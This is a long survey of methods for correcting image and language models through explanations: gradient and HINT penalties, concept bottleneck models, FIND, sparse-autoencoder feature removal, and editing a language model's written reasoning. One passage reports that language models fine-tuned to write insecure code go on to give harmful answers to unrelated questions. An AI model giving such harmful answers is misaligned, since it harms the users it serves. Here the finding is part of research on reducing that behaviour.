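Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on a set of questions whose usual answers differ between training and test. For example, the most common answer to "What sport ...?" might be tennis in one and volleyball in the other. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 46.7%, with human maps for only 6% of the training data. They also tried training the network's attention, the scores it computes early on that determine which regions it passes forward. Accuracy stayed about the same (39.4%), apparently because later layers could still produce answers without using the picture. When they covered regions one at a time to see which mattered, the results agreed much better with the gradients than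 with the attention scores.

A year later, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the experiment with the wrong maps. Their network scored 40.1% without HINT and 48.2% with the human maps. It scored 48.0% when they inverted the maps, so that HINT rewarded the irrelevant regions, and 48.1% with random maps. Accuracy on the training questions, however, fell from 84% to between 71% and 74%. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that HINT helped by making the network less likely to give its habitual answers, which were wrong in this test. They got the same benefit without any maps by adding a term to the loss that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero.

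The human maps somewhat changed which regions influenced the network's answers. But even with them, the most influential region was among the three most relevant in only 30% of correct answers. So a rise in accuracy after a correction is weak evidence that the correction's content mattered, unless meaningless corrections don't produce the same rise.

### Six methods on the same tasks

Friedrich and colleagues ran this kind of control in their comparison of six methods. Besides the gradient penalty, counterexamples and HINT, they tested three other penalties that measure a network's reliance on the marked region in different ways. One uses Grad-CAM, a coarse saliency map from the network's later layers. Another uses influence functions, which estimate how changes to a training image would change the model. The third, CDEP, splits the network's output into a part from the marked region and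 a part from everything else. The researchers' version of HINT compares a Grad-CAM map directly with the region the user marked, instead of comparing rankings.

The tasks used the images of digits and garments with patches, and about 21,000 photographs of skin lesions, some with coloured patches next to the lesion. The table gives accuracy on test images in which the patches did not indicate the answer.

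| Training | Digits | Garments | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patches in the data | 98.8% | 89.1% | not available |
| Patches, no corrections | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Influence penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

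All six methods came close to full repair on the digits. On the garments, the gradient penalty, the influence penalty and counterexamples again came close to full repair. Two other penalties produced about two thirds of the repair, and HINT produced none. None of the six methods improved accuracy on the skin images.

Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of the confounding region an explanation highlights. They call this the wrong-reason score, and lower is better. Each column below uses a different kind of explanation.

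| Training | Digits, gradients | Digits, Grad-CAM | Digits, LIME | Skin, gradients | Skin, Grad-CAM | Skin, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 23% | 39% | 60% | 33% | 35% | 64% |
| Gradient penalty | 0% | 13% | 32% | 17% | 27% | 59% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 12% | 2% | 33% | 12% | 1% | 35% |
| Influence penalty | 2% | 15% | 38% | 17% | 29% | 58% |
| CDEP | 15% | 28% | 38% | 26% | 5% | 67% |
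| HINT | 12% | 47% | 54% | 31% | 22% | 61% |
| Counterexamples | 7% | 15% | 37% | 33% | 37% | 62% |

The gradient and Grad-CAM penalties each lower the score most on the kind of map they are based on, but they also lower it on the other kinds. On the skin images, most methods somewhat reduced the highlighting of the patches, while counterexamples left it almost unchanged.

Friedrich and colleagues take the lower scores on the skin images as a sign that the corrections worked, even though accuracy didn't rise. Another of their results is a reason for caution. The uncorrected network scored 93.0% on a test set whose harmless lesions had patches beside them and 88.4% on one without patches. After training with the gradient penalty, the network scored 94.2% and 88.1%. The gap grew slightly, so the network probably still benefited from the patches.

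#### Faulty and scarce feedback

Real users will sometimes mark the wrong place, so Friedrich and colleagues tested marks on parts of the image that contained neither the patch nor the object. Ideally, these marks should change nothing. Accuracy rose by 3 points on the digits and 1 on the garments with the gradient penalty, and hardly changed with counterexamples. The influence penalty lowered it by 22 points on the digits and 37 on the garments. CDEP raised accuracy on the digits by 17.8 points with the meaningless marks and 18.2 with correct ones. Shrestha and colleagues found much the same pattern with HINT.

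Marks that covered only half of the right area did less harm. With them, the gradient penalty gained nearly as much on the digits as it did with complete marks, and about three quarters as much on the garments. Counterexamples gained only 3 points on the garments instead of 29, because the copies still showed half of the patch. HINT gained 21 points on the garments when the marks covered half of each garment but nothing when they covered all of it, so its failure in the main comparison may have more to do with the details of training than with rewards themselves.

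In the main comparison, every training image came with a correction. When Friedrich and colleagues supplied fewer corrections, the gradient penalty needed only a few dozen to overcome the patches in the digits, while counterexamples needed many more. This may be because a few dozen copies are a tiny share of 60,000 training images. Counterexamples added less training time, though. Training took 96 seconds without corrections, 178 with counterexamples, 492 with the gradient penalty and 1,009 with the influence penalty.

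Users often discover a confounder only after the network has learned to rely on it. To simulate this, Friedrich and colleagues trained networks on the patched images for 50 rounds before turning on the corrections. The networks recovered with every method except CDEP and the influence penalty.

No person gave feedback in any of these tests. The experimenters had added the patches to the digits and garments themselves, so they knew the exact locations, and a program generated even the faulty marks. The experimenters also set the strength of each penalty by trying many values and keeping the one with the best test accuracy. Someone with an unknown confounder in their data has no such test set. The benchmark therefore shows what the methods can do with good marks and settings, but not whether users could supply them.

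### Removing a wrong reason without teaching the right one

The two-weight model makes penalties look better than they are, because the influence taken from the background can only move to the bird. Suppose the pictures of water birds also have an unnoticed signature in the corner. The three weights must now add up to 2, and the user has penalised only the background. Training lowers the background's weight to about 0.1 and raises the bird's and the signature's equally, to about 0.95 each.

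In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) argue against the whole family of penalties because a network that avoids one wrong reason doesn't necessarily learn the right one, and nobody can list every possible wrong reason in advance. They also point out that the two parts of the loss can pull the weights in opposite directions, so the network learns slowly or gets stuck. They add that removing a known confounder from the data is simpler and more effective.

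An alternative method uses marks on the region the network should rely on. The network processes each picture twice, once whole and once with everything outside the marked region blacked out. An extra layer learns to make the network's internal features for the whole picture resemble those for the marked region. Training alternates between this step and ordinary training on the labels, so the two aims never conflict within the same update.

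In one test, Tao and Shokri trained networks on simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round heads, then tested them on plain triangles and circles to see whether they had learned the difference between the heads. After 100 training drawings, networks trained on labels alone scored 62%, those with the gradient penalty 61%, and those with the new method 81%. After 1,000 drawings, the scores were 85%, 82% and 92%. Ross and colleagues designed the gradient penalty for data with a known confounder, which most of these tests lacked. But when Tao and Shokri added squares that revealed the class, their method still did best on clean images. The evidence comes from small networks and datasets, and Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method can't force a network to use only the right reasons.

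A more recent experiment shows how hard it is to improve a network's reasons and its answers together. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, trained a network to label the person in a photograph as male or female. They had 1,830 photographs with exact outlines of the people and treated everything outside the outlines as irrelevant. They tried CAIPI, the gradient penalty and a combination of the two, with five selected photographs per round.

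| Training | Share of the person highlighted | Share of the background highlighted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 35% | 31% | 74.6% |
| CAIPI, best accuracy | 34% | 22% | 75.4% |
| CAIPI, best focus on the person | 49% | 18% | 66.1% |
| Gradient penalty, best accuracy | 39% | 19% | 72.4% |
| Combination, best accuracy | 47% | 18% | 74.9% |

The combination looks best because it moved the network's focus to the person without lowering accuracy. But with only 257 test photographs, the gain from CAIPI's most accurate version means about two more were classified correctly, and the table shows the best of 22 variants.

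Satriani and colleagues also report that corrections made the network fairer, because its mistakes were more evenly divided between men and women. Women made up 53.8% of the mistakes without corrections and 52.0% with the version of CAIPI that focused best on the person. But women were no better off, because that version made more mistakes overall. By these figures, misclassified photographs of women made up about 18% of the test set, compared with 14% without corrections.

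In most cases, corrections worked better on photographs that the network classified correctly and with high confidence than on those it classified with low confidence. This fits Teso and Kersting's point that a model relying on a strong confounder can be both confident and correct. Marking a region doesn't exclude misleading features inside it. The outlines include people's clothes, so a network can use only the permitted region and still rely on stereotyped clothing. Here too the feedback was simulated, with the outlines used in place of a user's corrections.

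### Corrections in words, and fewer of them

Outlining regions in image after image is tedious, and experts may find it easier to put an objection into words. *Explanation-Driven Interventions for Artificial Intelligence Model Customization* (Esposito, Calvano and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for physicians who examine nasal cells under a microscope. A neural network sorts the cells into nine types, and the program, Rhino-Cyt, displays each cell's type with a written justification. The physician can change the type, rewrite the justification, or do both.

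The program records these edits for retraining. An edited reason can change a decision tree directly. For a neural network, Esposito and colleagues propose turning the edits into additional training data, and they list several techniques that might do this. This is the difficult step, because a sentence about a cell's nucleus doesn't specify which pixels to penalise or what a counterexample should look like. They have not yet tested the design with physicians or measured its effect on accuracy.

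*GridVQA-X* (2026) applies the same basic tools to vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. It uses a grounding loss, a relative of HINT that penalises a model when its attention or the boxes it draws miss the relevant objects. By adjusting this loss, the researchers produced one model that relies on where objects are and another that relies on planted statistical cues instead. They use the pair to test explanation methods, since they know what each model relies on.

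Other recent work aims to reduce what the user has to notice and mark. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes a way to find associations that nobody thought to look for. One model writes a caption for each picture, and another extracts the objects, descriptions and settings mentioned in the caption, such as "smartphone" or "brick wall". The program merges words with the same meaning, then checks which of these things the vision-language model wrongly associates with a given query. A user can then judge a list of suspected associations, each named in words, instead of inspecting saliency maps.

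*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a way to correct a classifier using altered images that show what would change its answer. The user makes one decision per direction of change, whereas an earlier method required a person to judge each altered image separately. A user could then reject the background as a reason once, instead of marking it in every photograph.

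## Can users correct concepts instead of pixels and words?

A highlighted region shows where a network found its evidence, but not which property it used there. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, show this with images of handwritten digits, where each digit has its own colour in the training data but not in the test data. A simple network scored 100% in training and 23% on the test. It classified a zero as a nine because the zero had the colour of the training nines, yet the saliency map correctly highlighted the digit. A user could not fix this by marking pixels as irrelevant, since the same pixels carry both the colour and the shape.

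One solution is to let users correct concepts. A concept is a property that people have a name for, such as "grey" or "webbed feet", and that the model computes as a step toward its answer.

### Rules about properties

Stammer and colleagues built a harder test from computer-generated scenes. Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in training but can be any colour in the test. The second class has a similar confounder, a small sphere that is always metal in training. The third class contains a large blue sphere and a small yellow one, with no confounder. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on held-out scenes with the confounders and 70.3% on the test. Training it to highlight the right objects made the maps clearer but raised the test score only to 70.8%.

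Their own system works in two steps. The first turns the picture into a table, with a row for each object and columns for properties such as shape, size, material and each colour. The second predicts the class from the table, and the explanation shows which entries mattered. A user's rule becomes a second table of the same size, with a 1 in every entry that the model shouldn't use and a 0 elsewhere. For the rule "never use grey", the grey column contains a 1 for every object in every image. Training then applies the gradient penalty to the entries marked 1 instead of to pixels.

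The user can apply a rule to one image, to one class, or everywhere. "Never use the colour" would be too broad as a general rule here, because the third class depends on blue and yellow.

The rule against grey raised accuracy on the first class from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The classes are equally large in the test, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen, from about 96% to 83%. The rule seems to have caused this drop, although results varied a lot between runs. Feedback that stated the true rule for every class worked better, reaching 91.3% overall. A program simulated the user in all these tests.

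### Overwriting a concept

A concept bottleneck model also works in two steps, and the user can change the values passed between them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes how to turn an ordinary network into one. Trainers resize one layer to hold one number per concept and train each number to match the labels for its concept. The layers after it use only those numbers.

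Suppose a model tells water birds from land birds using three concepts, each with a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). It computes

score = 2 × webbed feet + 1 × flat bill − 2 × curved claws

and answers "water bird" if the score is above 0. In a photograph of a duck in long grass, the model gives webbed feet 0.1, flat bill 0.9 and curved claws 0.6. The score is 0.2 + 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.1, so the answer is "land bird". A user who can make out the feet changes the first value to 1. The score becomes 2 + 0.9 − 1.2 = 1.7, and the answer changes to "water bird". The user didn't need to know anything about the weights, or even which kind of bird it was.

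This repairs only mistakes in the first step. If the model had all three concepts right but gave "flat bill" a large negative weight, the user could get the right answer only by entering something false. The proper fix would be to change the weight, as Alice does with her words.

Koh and colleagues tested the idea on knee x-rays. A model graded each x-ray for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Models that identified 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 concepts, also improved substantially, but only after several corrections. Without corrections, these bottleneck models misidentified 20–24% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

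Concepts also gave some protection against confounders. When Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test, the ordinary network misclassified 63% of the images and the bottleneck models 48–50%. A concept such as a black wing occurs in many species, so it appears against many backgrounds in training.

The corrections in these tests came from stored labels, not from people. For the birds, the labels described the typical member of each species instead of the bird in the photograph, so a correction also revealed information about the species. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results optimistic. A newer test, in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), has the same weakness. Its system writes a caption for a picture and classifies the caption. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points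 on the classes the system most often got wrong, but the researchers used the right answer to choose the concept.

### Making a correction last

The correction to the duck changes one number for one photograph. The weights that compute "webbed feet" from the pixels stay the same, so the model will probably make the same mistake with the next duck in long grass.

In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023) add a memory to the model. When a user corrects a photograph, the program stores the correction with the network's internal description of the image, which is the set of numbers it computes just before predicting the concepts. For each new photograph, the program finds the stored mistake with the most similar description. If the two descriptions are close enough, it applies the old correction. Otherwise, it leaves the prediction alone.

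The cut-off for "close enough" determines how widely a correction applies. If it is too strict, the user has to correct every duck separately, but if it is too loose, the program may also mark a pheasant in long grass as having webbed feet. With values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the pheasant scores −1.3 and is correctly classified as a land bird, but the borrowed correction would raise its score to 0.5. Steinmann and colleagues choose the loosest cut-off that doesn't lower accuracy on examples with known answers.

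They compared the memory with further training on the same corrected examples.

| Task | No reuse | Further training | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species, in altered copies of corrected photographs | 64.8% | 74.7% | 69.1% |
| Odd or even digits, with few nines in the training data | 91.2% | 91.8% | 94.0% |
| Odd or even digits, with colour as a confounder | 68.6% | 88.1% | 74.9% |

Further training did better than the memory on two of the three tasks. The bird test was also easy for the memory, because the new images were blurred, recoloured or otherwise altered versions of images already in it. The memory's advantages are practical, since it needs no retraining and a user can look through it and delete a correction that turns out to be wrong.

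The memory can also flag new images that resemble earlier mistakes, so the user knows where to look. On the coloured digits, it ranked a wrong prediction as more suspicious than a right one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for a method based on the model's confidence. This could help with models that are confident because of a confounder, although the memory needed a few examples without the confounder.

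Another way to make a correction last is to change what the concept means. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), a language model reads clinical notes and records which concepts apply to each patient. Clinicians review the concepts, the annotations and the wrong predictions, and data scientists turn the clinicians' objections into new instructions for the language model. A changed instruction can affect every patient, but clinicians depend on the data scientists to write it.

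### What people do with the controls

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people make the corrections themselves. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a bottleneck model, which had a slider for each of 22 concepts. Seven of the twelve moved a slider, and 14 of their 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis.

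In a second experiment, people played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Of the 52 participants who had sliders, 23 used them. About two thirds of their changes looked more like exploration or uncertainty than correction, because participants moved the same slider repeatedly or left it at an intermediate value. Concepts brought people's choices closer to the model's but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

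*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments with 705 people. In the first, each participant judged whether ten emails were fraudulent. The model classified eight of the ten correctly. People were right 76% of the time without help, 81% when they saw the model's answer, and 83% when they also saw its six concepts, such as "time pressure". Accuracy was also 83% when they could change the concepts. The differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant.

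Seeing the concepts did help on emails that the model got wrong. People who saw the concepts judged 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. Participants also used the controls sensibly, mostly changing concepts that the model had got wrong.

The second experiment used two similar species of sparrow. Few people know them, but their markings are easier to agree on than the tone of an email. Across both experiments, Bogani and colleagues found that adding concepts to the model's answer helped only when the task seemed hard, the concepts were easy to identify and people actively used the controls. The evidence that active use matters is weaker because participants chose whether to use the controls, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

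### When a concept carries more than its name

A correction can also fail because the number labelled "webbed feet" contains other information. Suppose it is usually 0.95 when there is a lake in the picture and 0.75 when there isn't. Both values count as "yes", so the concept looks accurate, but the second step can use the difference to detect the lake. Researchers call this concept leakage. A user who changes the number to 1 removes the information about the lake, so the answer may get worse even though the correction is true.

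*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible score from the true concepts alone. If two equally common species share all their concepts, a model using only those concepts can distinguish them at most half the time. A model with 80% accuracy must be getting the other 30 points from information outside the true concepts.

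Koh and colleagues had already found that when they trained the x-ray model with much more weight on the grade than on the concepts, correcting its concepts to their true values slightly increased its error.

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower ordinary accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test in which one simple classifier predicts the answer from the true concepts and another predicts it from the model's concept values. If the second does better, the values contain information beyond the true concepts. Testing corrections is a less reliable check. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), poor results after corrections are a sure sign of leakage, but good results don't rule it out.

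Some models leak by design because their builders add a direct path from the image to the answer to make up for an incomplete list of concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such a path as a channel that can carry information about both the concepts and the answer. In the duck example, the user could correct the feet concept, but the grass could still count towards "land bird" through the direct path.

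The concept labels may also be wrong from the start. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) simulates this by randomly flipping labels in the training data. A different training loss reduced the damage at every level of error tested, and some models were largely unaffected even with 40% of the labels flipped. Random errors are probably easier to handle than consistent ones. If annotators tick "webbed feet" whenever they see water, the model will learn to do the same.

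### Switching off what a network has learned

Bottleneck models need someone to choose the concepts and label many examples before training. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) instead start with an ordinary trained network and ask people what its learned features respond to.

Their text classifiers each had 30 such features. For each one, the program made a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it most. Ten workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk then chose the class the cloud suggested, or said it could be either. If the majority disagreed with how the network used the feature, the program switched it off and retrained the final layer. This correction is global, like Alice's removal of a word from her list, but it applies to a pattern that nobody had named.

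The table gives F1 scores averaged over the classes. The number of features is an average of three networks.

| Test | Features switched off | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse, from biographies | 11.3 | 0.950 | 0.934 |
| Abusive or harmless posts | 12 | 0.783 | 0.770 |
| Christian or atheist newsgroup posts | 14.3 | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| The same classifiers on web pages about religion | 14.3 | 0.731 | 0.799 |
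| Positive or negative clothing reviews | 6 | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| The same classifiers on music reviews | 6 | 0.695 | 0.701 |

Scores fell slightly on texts like the training data and rose on texts from elsewhere. The newsgroup classifiers had learned to recognise atheist posts by the names of people who wrote or appeared in them, such as Keith and Gregg. Those names helped only within the newsgroups. The clothing classifiers had learned fewer such unreliable cues, so they improved less.

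Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues aimed to reduce gender bias on the biographies and the abusive posts. They measured how far the error rates for texts mentioning men and texts mentioning women each were from the overall rate, and added the two differences. On the biographies, this total fell from 0.250 to 0.163 for one kind of error and from 0.338 to 0.149 for the other. On the abusive posts, it rose from 0.232 to 0.303 for harmless posts classified as abusive.

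The workers had kept features that responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women. When one person instead switched off every feature involving gender, the gap fell to 0.205, but the F1 score dropped to 0.743. Users can't remove the bias in such a mixed feature without also losing useful evidence. Larger networks also take more work to correct. Thirty word clouds are manageable, but BERT, a widely used language model at the time, has 768 features in its final layer.

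### Finding concepts inside a language model

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating such mixtures. It is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once:

activity ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Each v is a fixed pattern of activity, each f is the strength of that pattern in the current text, and b is a constant. Setting one f to zero removes that feature without changing the others. People can often describe what a feature responds to.

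In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this tool for a procedure called SHIFT. They trained a classifier, built on a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels did not distinguish profession from gender. The procedure had four steps.

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy, and keep the important ones. There were 67.
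2. Read the texts that activate each feature most, and check which words it makes the language model more likely to produce.
3. Set the features that are irrelevant to the task to zero. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promoted language associated with women.
4. If necessary, train the classifier again on the same data to recover lost accuracy.

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. If it ignored gender, its predictions would match gender 50% of the time.

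| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT nearly matched training on balanced data without using any biographies of female professors or male nurses. The same procedure failed with individual neurons, because the researchers couldn't interpret them. However, the researchers judged the features themselves, and they knew that gender was the confounder.

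*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) repeated the test on a larger model, with a language model as the judge. Scores with and without the judge's filter were closely correlated (0.81). Running the procedure without a person takes fewer resources, but it also leaves out the user's knowledge, which was supposed to matter.

A user who finds and removes one bad feature might see no effect. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight features of an image classifier one at a time, and the predicted class never changed. The evidence for each answer was spread over several features and parts of the image. Marks and colleagues, by contrast, removed most of the important features together.

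Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes unwanted concepts during training instead of afterwards. Researchers identify patterns in the model's internal activity that represent those concepts, then cancel these patterns throughout training so that the model has to learn the task without them. One test involved training language models to write insecure code, which can lead them to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method reduced such answers about tenfold without changing the training data or making the models worse at the task. Here too, specialists chose what to remove, and they had to suspect a problem before they could look for the concepts behind it.

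## How do people correct a language model's written reasoning?

A language model's written reasoning steps are ordinary text, so anyone who understands the problem can read them and object to one. Finding a faulty concept inside the model, by contrast, takes special tools and usually a specialist. The written steps may not be what actually produces the answer, but the model continues from the text already in the conversation, so a step that stays there can affect everything it writes afterwards.

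Suppose a teacher wants to give 24 pupils 3 notebooks each, and notebooks come in packs of 8 at $5 a pack. Asked for the total cost, the model writes:

1. 24 × 3 = 72 notebooks
2. 72 ÷ 8 = 8 packs
3. 8 × $5 = $40

The second step is wrong because 72 divided by 8 is 9, which makes the cost of the notebooks $45. The teacher can point this out in a new message. The model then receives the question, its whole faulty solution and the message, and writes another solution from the beginning. The teacher can instead edit the solution by changing "8 packs" to "9 packs" and deleting the third step. The model then continues from two correct steps and only has to work out 9 × $5.

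### An early corrector for explanation graphs

*Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2021) describes MERCURIE, a system that accepted corrections in words. It judged whether new information makes a conclusion more or less likely. For instance, if the ocean causes erosion, bigger waves make it more likely that rocks will shrink. One model drew a graph of the events involved and how they influence each other. A second model used a comment on the graph to produce a better one.

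Two judges looked at 100 of the original graphs and found that 70% repeated information. People found checking the graphs tiring, so a program detected the repetitions instead and described them in sentences, such as one stating that two events overlap. These comments identified the problem but didn't suggest a fix. The second model reduced the average number of repeated events per graph from 2.11 to 1.25.

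Correcting the graphs improved answers only slightly. A separate classifier was right 82.0% of the time without a graph, 82.5% with an uncorrected graph and 83.3% with a corrected one, so part of the total gain came from adding a graph at all. The feedback came from a rule, though it resembled what a person might say.

### Continuing from an edited answer

Current language models can read a comment without a second model to interpret it, but they don't always act on it correctly. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three failures. The model may change a correct part of its answer, for example from 72 notebooks to 62. It may ignore the comment and write "8 packs" again. Or it may accept the 9 packs but then make a new mistake further down, such as leaving the total at $40. The researchers suspected that wrong text was accumulating in the conversation and that models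 had trouble telling which part of an answer a comment referred to.

In their alternative, the user corrects the faulty passage and deletes whatever depends on it, and the model continues from there. They compared this with ordinary messages on five sets of problems: competition mathematics, questions from many academic subjects, graduate-level science, programming, and logic puzzles.

Software, not people, gave the feedback in this comparison. For most problems, the language model GPT-5 mini had the correct answer and wrote a comment on the earliest serious mistake, suggesting a fix without giving the final answer. For the logic puzzles, a solver program supplied the corrections. The tested model either received the comment as a message or continued from a version of its answer that GPT-5 mini had edited to match the comment. All the tested models were open and had between 4 and 70 billion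 weights.

In-place editing gave the best results on all five sets for the three smallest models. The table covers two of them, Qwen with 7 billion weights and Gemma with 4 billion, and shows the share of problems solved after up to nine corrections. To separate the effect of the edit from the effect of making it in place, the table also includes a variant in which GPT-5 mini edits the answer in the same way, but the edited answer arrives in a new message and the old conversation stays in view.

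| Problems and model | Before feedback | Ordinary messages | Edited answer in a new message | In-place editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| Mathematics, Gemma | 49.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| Science, Qwen | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Science, Gemma | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

On the science questions, most of the gain came from writing the correction into the answer. Continuing directly from the edited text added another 8 points for Qwen, but helped Gemma answer only two more of the 126 questions correctly. On the mathematics problems, Qwen did no better when it received the edited answer in a new message than when it received ordinary comments. Its whole gain came from continuing directly from the edited text, without the old conversation.

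GPT-5 mini is stronger than the models it was correcting, so its edits might have done some of the reasoning for them. That can't easily explain the difference between the last two columns, since the same editor worked on both. It could explain part of the advantage over ordinary messages, although another language model that checked edits judged that at most 1.6% rewrote more than the comment required. It also judged that only 41% of the edits to mathematics answers were fully appropriate. Many fixed only part of the problem or deleted steps that were still valid, so a careful person might get better results.

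The advantage of in-place editing over messages was usually smaller in the larger models. Gemma with 27 billion weights scored 92.4% on the mathematics problems with editing and 91.0% with messages. On the science questions, it scored 58.7% with editing and 51.6% with messages. Llama with 70 billion weights did slightly worse with editing than with messages on the logic puzzles when it received only two corrections per round.

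In this test, corrections also worked much better when they included a fix. When comments identified a mistake but didn't suggest a fix, Qwen solved 23.0% of the science questions with in-place editing and 15.9% with messages. When they did suggest one, it solved 69.1% and 46.0%. Deleting a wrong step still helps somewhat when the user has nothing to replace it with.

### What the model keeps and what it changes

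The logic puzzles made it possible to measure the three failures separately. Each puzzle is a grid, with cells for facts such as who lives in which house, and every cell is either right or wrong. After each correction, Choi and colleagues measured:

- **Retention:** the share of right cells that stayed right.
- **Uptake:** the share of cells named in the feedback that became right.
- **Further correction:** the share of wrong cells the feedback didn't mention that became right anyway.

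With ordinary messages, retention stayed above 90%, so damage to correct parts was the smallest problem. Uptake fell as the conversation grew longer, and further correction eventually dropped below 10%. In-place editing led to higher uptake than ordinary messages in the later rounds and more further correction throughout, but retention was generally lower in the two larger models. Someone who edits a step still has to check what the model writes after it.

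Some of the decline may have occurred because the models fixed the easier mistakes first. To test the effect of the earlier conversation, the researchers had the models write each answer again, seeing only the question, the latest answer and the latest feedback. The full conversation helped models keep correct cells, but it made two of the three small models worse at correcting cells that the feedback hadn't mentioned. The researchers suspect that models copy their earlier text, which preserves both right and wrong answers. This is consistent with Ni's results on exam questions, where a note with the right answer worked far more often when the model couldn't see its earlier reasoning.

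Removing old messages isn't enough if the faulty answer remains. Choi and colleagues also tried giving models only the latest answer and the three most recent comments. On the mathematics problems, Qwen finished at 77.4% with this shortened history and 86.2% with the whole conversation.

In a separate study, fifteen people who had each written at least one academic paper in English corrected summaries of papers they knew well. They tried ordinary messages, in-place editing and a mixture of the two, then rated each on five scales from 1 to 10. Editing scored higher than messages on every scale, with the largest difference in how tired people felt. After each message, the model rewrote the whole summary, so participants had to reread all of it to see what had changed.

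Participants rated the combination of messages and editing highest on every measure. They liked messages when they knew what they wanted but not how to word it, and editing when they only needed to fix a phrase. Many first used messages to reorganise the summary and then edited the details. The study didn't measure whether the finished summaries were more accurate.

### Turning the edit into a new prompt

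A model can continue from edited text only if the service lets users write part of the model's answer. *Deep Interaction* avoids this requirement by turning the edit into a new question for the model.

1. The user edits the written reasoning.
2. A program compares the two versions to find what changed.
3. It shortens the steps before the edit and hides their numbers, highlights the edit itself, and deletes the steps after it, apart from any headings.
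4. Another language model condenses the result. The program sends this to the original model together with the question.

The developers made these changes because models tended to repeat their mistakes when the new prompt was too similar to the old text. In the notebook example, the model would still have the step of multiplying pupils by notebooks, but it would have to recalculate the 72.

The main test used 20,000 difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The model solved 54.2% on the first attempt. After one round of correction, it had solved 65.2% with messages and 74.9% with edits. After four rounds, it had solved 80.4% with messages and 86.7% with edits. In a separate comparison, three commercial models also did better with edits than with messages. The last two columns of the table show how often a correction led to the right result for the step it addressed.

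| Model | Solved at first | Solved within two rounds, messages | Solved within two rounds, edits | Successful corrections, messages | Successful corrections, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 77.7% | 85.0% | 67.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 52.0% | 85.3% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 90.1% |
| Claude 3.7 | 58.8% | 87.5% | 90.6% | 70.9% | 83.5% |

The developers report an average relative gain of over 25% in correction success. In mathematics, for example, the success rate rose from 55.2% to 72.2%, which is an increase of 17 percentage points and a relative gain of 31%. For the three commercial models, the relative gain was between 14% and 18%. The method also used about 40% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), mainly because it didn't resend the whole conversation each time.

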